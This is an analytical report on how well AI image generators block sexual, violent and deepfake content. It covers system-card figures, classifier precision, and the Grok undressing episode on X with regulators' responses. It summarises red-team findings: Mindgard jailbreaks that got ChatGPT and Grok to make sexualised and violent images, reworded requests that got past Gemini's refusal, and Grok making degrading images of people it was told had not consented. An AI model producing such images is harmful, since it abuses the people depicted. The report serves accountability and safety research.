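| Policy area | Harmless image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including compromising depictions of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
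| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

OpenAI depends far more on its classifiers to stop sexual images than political ones, because most political prompts led to a harmless picture anyway. If the checks had stopped only 90% of the sexual attempts that did not end in a harmless picture, the share of unsafe images could have risen from 0.5% to about 9%. For political prompts, the same failure rate could have raised the share from 0.35% to about 1%. Both estimates are upper limits, because some of the blocked prompts would have produced harmless pictures.

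The checks were weakest on wrongdoing. They stopped about 78% of the attempts that did not end in a harmless picture, compared with more than 99% for sexual prompts. Sexual images are usually easy to recognize, but a picture that helps someone commit fraud may look like an ordinary document.

The table doesn't show how well the checks stop sexual deepfakes, because its sexual row doesn't separate pictures of real people from pictures of invented ones. It also has no separate result for fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, which OpenAI put in its "other" category with religious satire and attempts to trick the system.

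Some rows are probably also based on small counts. OpenAI gives only percentages, but the results for sexual content fit a set of 193 prompts, in which 0.52% would be one image and the 2.07% for Images 2.0 would be four. A set two or three times that size would also fit. Different results on a few prompts could have changed the ranking.

The two cards' totals are not comparable. In April, 27 of 3,112 images from Images 2.0 in standard mode (0.9%) were violations that both checks had missed. In September, OpenAI put the rate for the same model at 1.64%. The two tests cannot have been the same, and the prompts, grading or safeguards may all have changed. The only direct comparison slightly favors Images 2.5, but comparing its September rate of 1.09% with the April rate for Images 2.0 would make the newer model look less safe.

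### Lower scores elsewhere

Few companies publish what share of unsafe content the checks inside their own products catch, but researchers can test public moderation tools. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers' verdicts on 400 generated images with the labels of two people, who marked the images as safe or unsafe. The safety checker built for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a later research classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

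Agreement rates can make a tool look better at catching harmful images than it is, because they also count the harmless images it passes. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) measured recall, the share of harmful images a tool catches, using 1,500 generated images that people had rated. OpenAI's tool was right about 93.4% of the images it flagged as violent, but it caught only 68.6% of the violent ones. Amazon's Rekognition caught 63.4% and ShieldGemma 37.2%. OpenAI's tool caught 14.9% of the self-harm images.

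Those numbers are far below those in OpenAI's system cards but don't contradict them, because the Moderation API is a general tool for developers, not the reasoning monitor that screens ChatGPT's images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also counted even mildly violent pictures as unsafe, which a tool with a higher threshold is designed to allow. Still, a small company that adds a free classifier to an image generator should not expect anything close to 96%.

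Some of the disagreement is among the human raters in that study, who agreed almost perfectly about sexual and violent images but less about stereotypes and hate speech, where a symbol's meaning depends on context. No classifier can agree with a standard more closely than the people applying it agree with each other, so figures for those categories will always be less certain.

An overall recall figure can also hide large differences between racial groups. In November 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM classifier for other organisations and published its results by estimated race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged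 as showing Black children, two and a half to four times the miss rate for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing results that show the gap, since other makers of CSAM classifiers publish no comparable results and may do no better. They also note that the gap matters in practice only if the test images resemble real cases. If the images do, a provider could meet a high overall recall target and still leave some children much less protected than others.

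### Why most blocks can be wrong

Recall is the share of violating requests that a classifier catches. It does not measure how often a block is correct, which also depends on what share of all requests are violations.

A hypothetical service receives a million image requests, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its checks catch 96% of the violating requests (their recall) and wrongly block 1% of the permitted ones (their false-positive rate). They therefore block 960 violating requests and 9,990 permitted ones, so only about 9% of the 10,950 blocks are correct.

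The general formula for precision, with recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of requests that violate the rules, is:

precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Precision depends heavily on p, the share of requests that are violations. If one request in ten were a violation, 91% of the blocks made by the same checks would be correct. A test made up mostly of hostile prompts is closer to that case, so precision measured there would greatly overstate precision on ordinary traffic.

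When violations are rare, raising recall barely increases the share of blocks that are correct. Even with perfect recall, only about 9% of the invented service's blocks would be correct, and the rest would fall on permitted requests. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more. In OpenAI's 2025 test of prompts reflecting real-world use, its blocks alone stopped 0.4% of permitted prompts. At that rate, about 19% of the invented service's blocks would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

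If the hypothetical service generated 4 billion images a week, the volume OpenAI reports, it would wrongly block about 40 million requests and still let 160,000 violations through weekly. OpenAI has not published false-positive rates for Images 2.0 or 2.5, so nobody outside the company can repeat this calculation with real figures.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's CSAM classifier is precise in use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would make each flag about twice as likely to be right. Human reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

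That 72% is far better than 9 in 100, even though CSAM is presumably a tiny share of uploads. One reason is that it covers only flags above a strict confidence threshold. A strict threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more abusive images, and the figure doesn't show how many were missed. Some of the other 28% may also have been abusive, since reviewers were confirming new material and the rest may include known files or cases they could not settle.

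The precision a provider needs depends on what it does with a flag. A user whose harmless picture is blocked may be annoyed, but can rephrase the request or give up. A wrongful ban is more serious, and a false report of child abuse can bring the police to someone's home. A provider can therefore reasonably block an image on fairly weak evidence, but it should have a person review the case, or wait for a pattern of flags, before it acts against the user.

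## Do these safeguards hold when outsiders test them?

The safeguards do not hold reliably. In 2025 and 2026, journalists and security researchers repeatedly got sexualised, violent or degrading pictures from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, sometimes just by asking. OpenAI fixed failures that outsiders had reported, but modified requests soon produced similar pictures. These tests are strong evidence that the safeguards can fail, but give only a weak indication of how often.

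### Plain requests

In December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of fully clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Some traded advice in a Reddit forum, where one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and another supplied the altered version. WIRED's own tests, though limited, showed that basic requests in English could produce such pictures (Mwende, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, 2025), so an abuser would not have needed technical skill.

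After WIRED alerted it, Reddit removed the request and the picture and banned the forum. Google pointed to its ban on "sexually explicit content". OpenAI said it had loosened some rules that year on adult bodies in nonsexual situations. It said it still prohibited altering another person's likeness without consent and banned some users who made explicit deepfakes.

These replies don't show whether any safeguard malfunctioned. A picture of a woman in a bikini may not count as sexually explicit, so a classifier that applied Google's rule correctly might let it through. OpenAI's rule does cover the picture, but it depends on whether the woman consented, which the system cannot determine. In the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), eight senators asked Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit whether their rules on intimate imagery covered suggestive pictures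 that stop short of nudity. They did not send the letter to OpenAI.

The Guardian ran another test using plain requests in October 2026, after Julien Odoul, a French far-right member of parliament, posted an altered picture showing a real Muslim woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Nobody has established which software made it. The newspaper asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini at first declined, saying it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but produced the picture when the Guardian reworded the request. Claude, which has no image generator, said it would not make such an edit.

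The woman in the Guardian's picture was AI-generated. This avoided using a real person in the test, but it also means ChatGPT and Grok may not have broken any rule about consent. Gemini's behaviour is harder to defend, because the reason it gave for declining applied equally to the reworded request. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment to the Guardian, so it is unclear which of them considered the result a failure.

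### Repairs that did not last

Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, found on 1 January 2026 that it could get ChatGPT to produce sexualised images of real people. It told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February, according to its notice, *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But in June, almost five months after first reporting it to OpenAI, Mindgard told the BBC that it could still get ChatGPT to produce nude deepfakes of real people by changing its approach.

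The BBC's report was mainly about a separate failure in which, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), ChatGPT produced gory scenes, pictures of captives and sexual violence in response to a request that asked for none of them. Mindgard had reported this to OpenAI in May. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not replied to the researchers by 22 June, although it had answered the BBC.

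OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of request. It said this two and a half to seven weeks after Mindgard's report, depending on when in May Mindgard sent it. Mindgard said that small changes to the request still produced disturbing pictures.

A repair that teaches a system to recognise one request may do little to stop a reworded version. Researchers reported at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, that rewritten requests raised one older generator's rate of explicit images from zero to over half. A better output classifier should be harder to evade by rewording because it judges the picture itself. Both failures returned, which suggests that OpenAI's repairs dealt mostly with the requests, but outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI has not described what it changed.

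One company's repair also does nothing for people whose photographs an abuser uploads elsewhere. In July, Mindgard found that the request it had used on ChatGPT also produced sexual and violent images on Grok, as Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports. (A jailbreak is a request designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

### What a successful test proves

If a tester gets a forbidden picture even once, the system can produce it and deliver it to a user. Estimating how often that happens also requires the number of attempts and some reason to think the test requests resemble those of real users. News reports seldom supply either. Testers look for weak points, and reporters have less reason to publish when all their requests are blocked.

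A short test that finds no failures is not very reassuring either. In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, one of its Images 2.5 models, 1.09% of hostile requests got through. At that rate, a reporter who tried 20 such requests would have about an 80% chance of finding no failure. Even 50 independent tries without a failure would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

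Reuters reporters got sexualised pictures from Grok in response to 45 of 55 requests, Malwarebytes reports. Because Reuters counted every attempt, the result shows how the system handled those requests in that period, though not what share of all Grok's pictures were abusive.

Testers also cannot see which layer failed. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the violent pictures, wrote that ChatGPT's content filters "completely fell away". But he would have seen the same pictures if every filter had run and misjudged them, if one had not run at all, or if OpenAI had set a threshold too high. When a request is blocked, testers likewise cannot tell which layer stopped it. OpenAI's logs could show which layer was responsible, but outside testers do not have them.

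Nightingale also thought the pictures reflected real images of murdered women in the training data. This is possible, but the output alone is not proof, because generators can also make such pictures by recombining harmless ones.

The law limits how anyone can test safeguards against CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, explained in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that US law has no exception for research or testing that produces illegal imagery. Testers have to stop before they make the material they want to prevent, a limit that abusers ignore. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that further testing of Grok would probably turn up material "that will trigger police at your door". The scarcity of published tests in this area therefore doesn't show that the safeguards work well.

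### Outside attacks and fixed test sets

A developer's fixed test set provides much of what a newspaper test lacks. OpenAI knows how many prompts it ran, can repeat them on a new model and can see which check stopped each one.

But a fixed set of prompts does not change when a request fails, whereas a person can learn from the failure and try something else. Prompts that OpenAI wrote in advance may also miss approaches that nobody there has thought of. OpenAI says that its Images 2.5 results apply only to the test set, models and safeguards it evaluated, and that its automated labels may contain errors. The results also go out of date. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, about two months after publishing the 1.09% figure.

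Outside researchers can run fixed tests too, and their results can look far worse. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models, including two image generators that were tested on T2ISafety, a public benchmark. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 gave them 40% of the time. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content.

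The prompts, graders and rules behind those figures differed, and OpenAI's rules permit some violence, so the figures do not show that Google's generator fails more than forty times as often as OpenAI's. To compare the companies, someone would have to put the same prompts through all their products and grade the pictures by one standard.

The benchmark is more useful for showing how the two generators fail. Nano Banana Pro tended to turn a risky request into a milder picture, much as safe completion does. Seedream either blocked the request or let it through, and *A Safety Report* found that the resulting images were often highly toxic. Two generators with the same failure rate could therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

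### What persistence does to a low failure rate

A rate of 1.09% describes a single attempt, but an abuser can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0109, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 42% of the time, and 100 attempts about 67% of the time. The same calculation for two of the subjects in OpenAI's test gives very different results:

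| Subject | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1.09% | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 25% | 77% | 95% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one request in ten has a 10.9% chance of getting through each time and the other nine never do, so the average is still 1.09%. Someone who picked one request at random and repeated it 50 times would succeed only about 10% of the time, because nine times in ten they would have picked a request that never works. Picking a new request at random each time would bring the chance of success back to 42%, and someone who worked out from the failures which requests were promising could do better.

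Mindgard's Grok test suggests that repeating a request sometimes works. When Axios tried the same request, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. In the Guardian's test, by contrast, Gemini changed its answer when the wording changed.

Attempts also stop being independent after the first success. Someone who has found a request that works can reuse it on other photographs or post it for others, as members of the Reddit forum did. A reused request may succeed far more than 1% of the time.

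The table overstates the danger in one respect. OpenAI counted any image that broke its rules, but an abuser usually wants a particular picture of a particular person, so some of the unsafe images would be useless to them.

### Why the earlier attempts matter

By the fiftieth attempt the provider has 49 earlier ones on record, but a check that considers each request alone ignores them.

OpenAI's results allow a rough estimate of how much an account's record of blocked requests could help limit misuse. In the Sunburst test, the checks blocked about 20 attempts for every unsafe image that would have reached the user. If a provider closed an account at its third blocked request, and attempts were independent, even a persistent user would have only about a 14% chance of getting an unsafe image before the account was closed.

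For sexual content the chance would be under 2%, because the checks blocked about 170 attempts for every unsafe image shown. For wrongdoing it would be about 52%. Most hostile requests about wrongdoing produced a harmless picture, which leaves no block on the user's record. A provider that counted only blocks would therefore miss most of the attempts, and would do better to record all hostile requests, regardless of the resulting picture.

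The estimate assumes that a user whose account is closed cannot open another. Simply counting blocks would also catch innocent people. If the checks wrongly blocked 0.4% of permitted requests, as OpenAI's did in its 2025 test of prompts reflecting real-world use, someone who made 1,000 harmless pictures would be blocked about four times and lose the account. Three blocks in ten minutes for edits to the same woman's photograph are much better grounds for acting than three in a year on unrelated subjects.

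## What stopped Grok's mass undressing of people on X?

Two changes that X and xAI made on 8 January 2026 probably did most to stop the mass undressing. They blocked the public Grok account on X from making sexualised edits of real people, and they limited its image generation to paying subscribers. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, because both came on the same day and publicity was also changing what people asked for. Even so, at the end of January Grok was still making sexualised pictures of real people for reporters who asked.

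### How the flood began

People could use Grok's image generator in three ways, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.) They could tag @Grok, xAI's account on X, and the picture would appear publicly in the thread. They could also use Grok on X, the chatbot inside X, or the standalone Grok app or website. Pictures made in the last two ways stayed private unless the user shared them.

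@Grok began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, and they could post the result back on X.

The number of images rose sharply about a week later. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before 31 December. On that day Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many. The timing suggests that Musk's post did more than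 the button to create the demand.

X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they learned of the abuse on 28 December and started their crisis protocol the same day. By 3 January, @Grok had posted that xAI had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The main changes followed within two weeks. The dates below come from the companies' account and a timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms.

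| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it |
| 8 January | xAI blocked sexualised edits of real people on @Grok, and X limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok |
| 14 January | xAI extended its block to Grok on X and the standalone service, and X announced technical limits and geoblocks |

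Users learned of the paywall on 9 January, which is why some accounts give that date. X announced the technical limits on 14 January. Its safety team said @Grok could no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users, DW reported. X also geoblocked some image generation in places where the content was illegal, but did not name the places. Gizmodo called the announcement "pretty confusing" because it set different rules for tagging @Grok and using the Grok tab on X.

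### Counting the pictures

In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) reported the first large count, made for AI Forensics. It covered 20,000 images, not filtered by subject, that @Grok generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. A Google vision model classified 53% of them as showing someone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions, although a check that small is accurate only to within about ten percentage points.

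Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. Of the mentions that were replies, 97.5% were replies to somebody else's post. That fits the many complaints from women who found altered pictures of themselves under their own posts. But the figure doesn't measure how often people edited a stranger's photograph, because the mentions included ordinary questions as well as image requests, which made up about a quarter or more of the total.

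The largest estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH applied that share to all 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

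Sampling error could shift the larger number by only about 30,000 either way. It matters more for the images of children, where the 101 cases in the sample are compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition is a bigger source of doubt. The CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include an invented character in a swimsuit, or a user who asked for a beach picture of himself. The 3 million are therefore sexualised images, and an unknown but probably large share of them are sexual deepfakes. Later accounts often drop this distinction, and the Canadian regulator described the whole estimate as deepfakes in its findings.

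Conger and colleagues used a narrower measure. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that @Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then reviewed a selection by hand. They made a deliberately conservative estimate that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women. Applying that share to all 4.4 million images from the nine days they studied gives 1.8 million.

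| Measurement | Days covered | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised men, women and children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics, repeat | 13 and 14 January | Not stated | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |

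Estimates for children differ more. Bouchaud's model classified 2% of all images, including those without people, as appearing to show someone aged 18 or under, mostly in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked that 2% by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. The CCDH found more than three times as many in a sample of the same size, but its sample covered later days and its count included more kinds of image.

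### Why the share fell

The last row of the table is the best evidence that something worked. AI Forensics used the same measure twice, and the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell by more than four fifths in about two weeks.

Musk's warning can't explain much of that. Most of the images that Conger and colleagues analysed came from the days after it, when @Grok was still posting hundreds of thousands of images a day. The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia came too late to have prompted the changes of 8 January. They probably also had little direct effect on the worldwide share, because most posts that tagged @Grok were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese.

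The remaining possible causes are the paywall, the technical block and changes in demand. The paywall changed who used the tool. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before it and nearly all of them afterwards.

But a paywall mainly reduces the number of images, while AI Forensics measured the share that showed people in minimal attire. Suppose @Grok had been making 1,000 images in some period, including 530 of people in minimal attire, and paying users made 22% of each group. If those users carried on as before and nobody new subscribed, the paywall would have cut the total to 220 images and the minimal-attire images to about 117. Both numbers would have fallen by 78%, so the share would still have been 53%. For the share to drop below 10%, fewer than 22 of the 220 images could have shown people in minimal attire, so something else must have removed most of the 117.

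The paywall alone could have lowered the share only if paying users had already been asking for very different pictures. Before the change, the rate would have had to be below 10% among paying users and about 65% among non-paying users. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but AI Forensics published no breakdown by paying status that could rule it out.

Payment might also have made people more careful. Fortune (2026) reported the argument that the company could more easily identify paying users who misused the feature. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake specialist, was not convinced, because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods.

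Whether the technical block caused the fall depends partly on when it began. X announced the block on the evening of 14 January, after AI Forensics had already measured most of the fall, so a block that started that evening could hardly have been the cause. But the companies told the Canadian regulator that @Grok had been blocking these edits since 8 January, and that the announcement coincided with extending the block to Grok's other versions. Horvath's reporting for NBC News after the paywall gives their claim some independent support. At that time the @Grok reply account seemed unable to make sexualised deepfakes, while the app, the website and the Grok tab on X could still undress people without their consent.

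Demand was changing at the same time. Some people presumably joined in because of Musk's joke and then lost interest, and press coverage and criminal investigations may have scared off others. People who wanted more explicit pictures could also move to Grok's website. Nobody has published daily counts of undressing requests and of how many @Grok fulfilled, which would separate these explanations. The block would deserve the credit if requests continued while the pictures stopped, but much less if both fell together.

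Two observations suggest that people were still asking Grok to undress people, since a drop in demand would not explain either one. After X's announcement, Conger and colleagues found that @Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but did make pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the summer, users were complaining on Reddit and deepfake forums about tighter moderation.

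The fall in the share may also overstate the improvement, because a classifier looking for underwear and bikinis might not count a picture of a woman whom @Grok has put into a leotard without her consent, though she may be just as distressed. Some abuse continued under any definition, since Fontana and colleagues still found it in about 3% of @Grok's image conversations in February and March.

X reported a smaller improvement than AI Forensics found. The company told the Canadian regulator in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not say how many violations there had been, so the regulator could not tell how many remained. The two figures may not conflict, because X was counting breaches of its own rules and may have compared different weeks.

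Removing the images after they were posted did not stop the mass undressing. When Bouchaud examined the data on 2 January, most of the content was still on X. X Corp. later said that by 6 March it had taken down 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII in response to reports from users in Canada. That figure excludes posts it found by other means, but it is tiny compared with the several hundred thousand images a day that Grok's account had been posting.

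Speed made more difference than any of these details. The CCDH's estimate of roughly 3 million sexualised images covers 11 days from 29 December, the day after the companies started their crisis protocol, so X and xAI knew about the problem throughout that period. The Canadian regulator criticised them for taking more than ten days to introduce the technical measures. Switching off image editing on @Grok while they worked on a narrower fix would have prevented most of the harm, though users would have lost the feature for those ten days.

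### Sexualised pictures elsewhere on Grok

After the announcement, Reuters had nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, test Grok. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating, telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Reuters introduced the results in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and The Independent gave the details in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

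In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. Thirty-one of those 45 included a warning that the person was especially vulnerable, and 17 included a statement that the reporters would use the pictures to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something or the difference was random. With so few requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Even the lower rate is hard to reconcile with the companies' account that from 14 January the same block covered every version of Grok. The first round might have been run while the change was still taking effect, but the second began almost two weeks later.

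ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests. Reuters staged the photographs with its own staff's consent. It did not ask for full nudity, so the test did not measure how well Grok blocked the most explicit material. The test showed that Grok often ignored the clearest evidence about consent that a user could give it. When Grok did not comply, it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no reply, returned a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person.

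Two other checks that week gave different results. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported for Euronews that Grok refused the outlet's own request for a sexual image a day later. Neither result is strong evidence, because Euronews made only one request and the 2,000 conversations don't measure how common the abuse was. xAI allows some sexual content, and many of the people shown may have been fictional. AI Forensics did find deepfakes of political figures in the conversations, along with pictures of suspected minors, which it reported to the French authorities.

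In June, WIRED checked hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, some of them photorealistic, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. They showed celebrities and a politician, and some links had appeared on X only days before. The website did not show when users had made the images and videos, so some may have been older than the January restrictions. The material disappeared after WIRED asked about it.

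Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. But much of what WIRED found was sexual scenes of celebrities whom the model can draw from their names, and a block on altering the clothes in a photograph does not prevent those.

### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

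Britain's Online Safety Act mainly regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users see each other's content. The Act covers the pictures that @Grok posts on X because other users can see them. X therefore has to assess the risk of illegal pictures of this kind, take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing them, and remove them quickly when it learns of them.

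Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act generally does not cover a picture made in a private exchange with a chatbot unless the chatbot searched the internet to make it, users can share it with other users of the service, or it is pornographic. If it is pornographic, the service must check users' ages, which keeps children from seeing the picture but does not protect the woman depicted. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though researchers had found more explicit material there than on X.

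On 6 February 2026 it became a crime in Britain to create, or ask for, a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent. Someone who used the Grok app for this could then be prosecuted, but Ofcom still had no power to act against xAI for producing the picture.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the case was still open but had narrowed. Ofcom found that some pornography on X was reaching accounts that had not passed an age check. The problem was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then set aside the duties on children's access to harmful content and concentrated on illegal content. It had not yet issued the provisional notice that must come before a final decision. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide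 revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching features that greatly changed those risks.

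X's published reports don't help its case. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of CSAM on X as a low risk. The case was still undecided on 3 December. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) explains that the €120 million fine X is fighting in an EU court, with support from the US government, comes from an earlier case about matters such as its blue checkmarks.

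EU law had a gap like Britain's. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act covered X but not Grok's website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same abilities available there. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in December. Canada's privacy law had no such gap, because it covers any business that handles personal information commercially, and the regulator counted a deepfake as personal information about the person it appears to show.

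The Canadian regulator was therefore able to rule against both companies in June. It recommended that they suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to yearly independent audits and quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards perform. If the regulator publishes those reports, they could supply the figures missing from the dispute over what worked in January.

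No regulator had reached a decision when the share of sexualised images fell, so formal enforcement did not cause the drop. Pressure may well have helped. France opened an investigation on 2 January, and on the day of the block and the paywall the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Malaysia's and the Philippines' blocks on Grok gave X a direct reason to introduce the new limits, and both countries lifted their blocks after X announced the limits.

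### Who is responsible for the pictures?

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. X argued that a person who tells @Grok to make a picture starts the process and determines the result. xAI described @Grok as similar in many ways to any other account on X. Musk's warning of 3 January reflected the same view, and he blamed the lapses in Grok's moderation on "adversarial hacking", as Huo reported for NPR.

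This argument is partly right. A person chose each photograph and wrote each request, often to humiliate a particular woman, and that person is now criminally liable under British law. Some users also worked to get around Grok's safeguards, and the companies told the Canadian regulator that this was how the abuse had spread in late December.

Clever attacks can't have been the main explanation. AI Forensics found that Grok responded to simple requests, so users didn't need to evade its safeguards. In a sample of 20,000 images selected without regard to subject, more than half showed people in minimal attire, a larger share than attacks by a few people would produce.

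AI Forensics concluded that the system "worked as intended" and that the abuse was foreseeable. The evidence that it was foreseeable is much stronger than the evidence that it was intended. xAI's terms prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and both companies denied ever wanting Grok to make sexualised deepfakes. But in its privacy assessment, xAI had considered that people might use the model for sexual exploitation and rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk. It never assessed @Grok separately, arguing that the account was only another way to reach existing services. The regulator disagreed because @Grok publishes its pictures to everyone who can see the thread.

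The regulator also rejected the wider argument that users were responsible for obtaining consent, because X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. The companies admitted that they had no process for obtaining consent. The regulator accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general-purpose network, but held that the companies therefore had to prevent sexualised deepfakes by other means.

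The events of January support the regulator on this point. X had much the same users on 13 January as on 7 January, and the pictures became far less common after the companies changed what @Grok would do and who could use it. Three competing chatbots had declined the requests that Grok accepted, so stronger safeguards were possible. SpaceX, which has owned both companies since February, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok.

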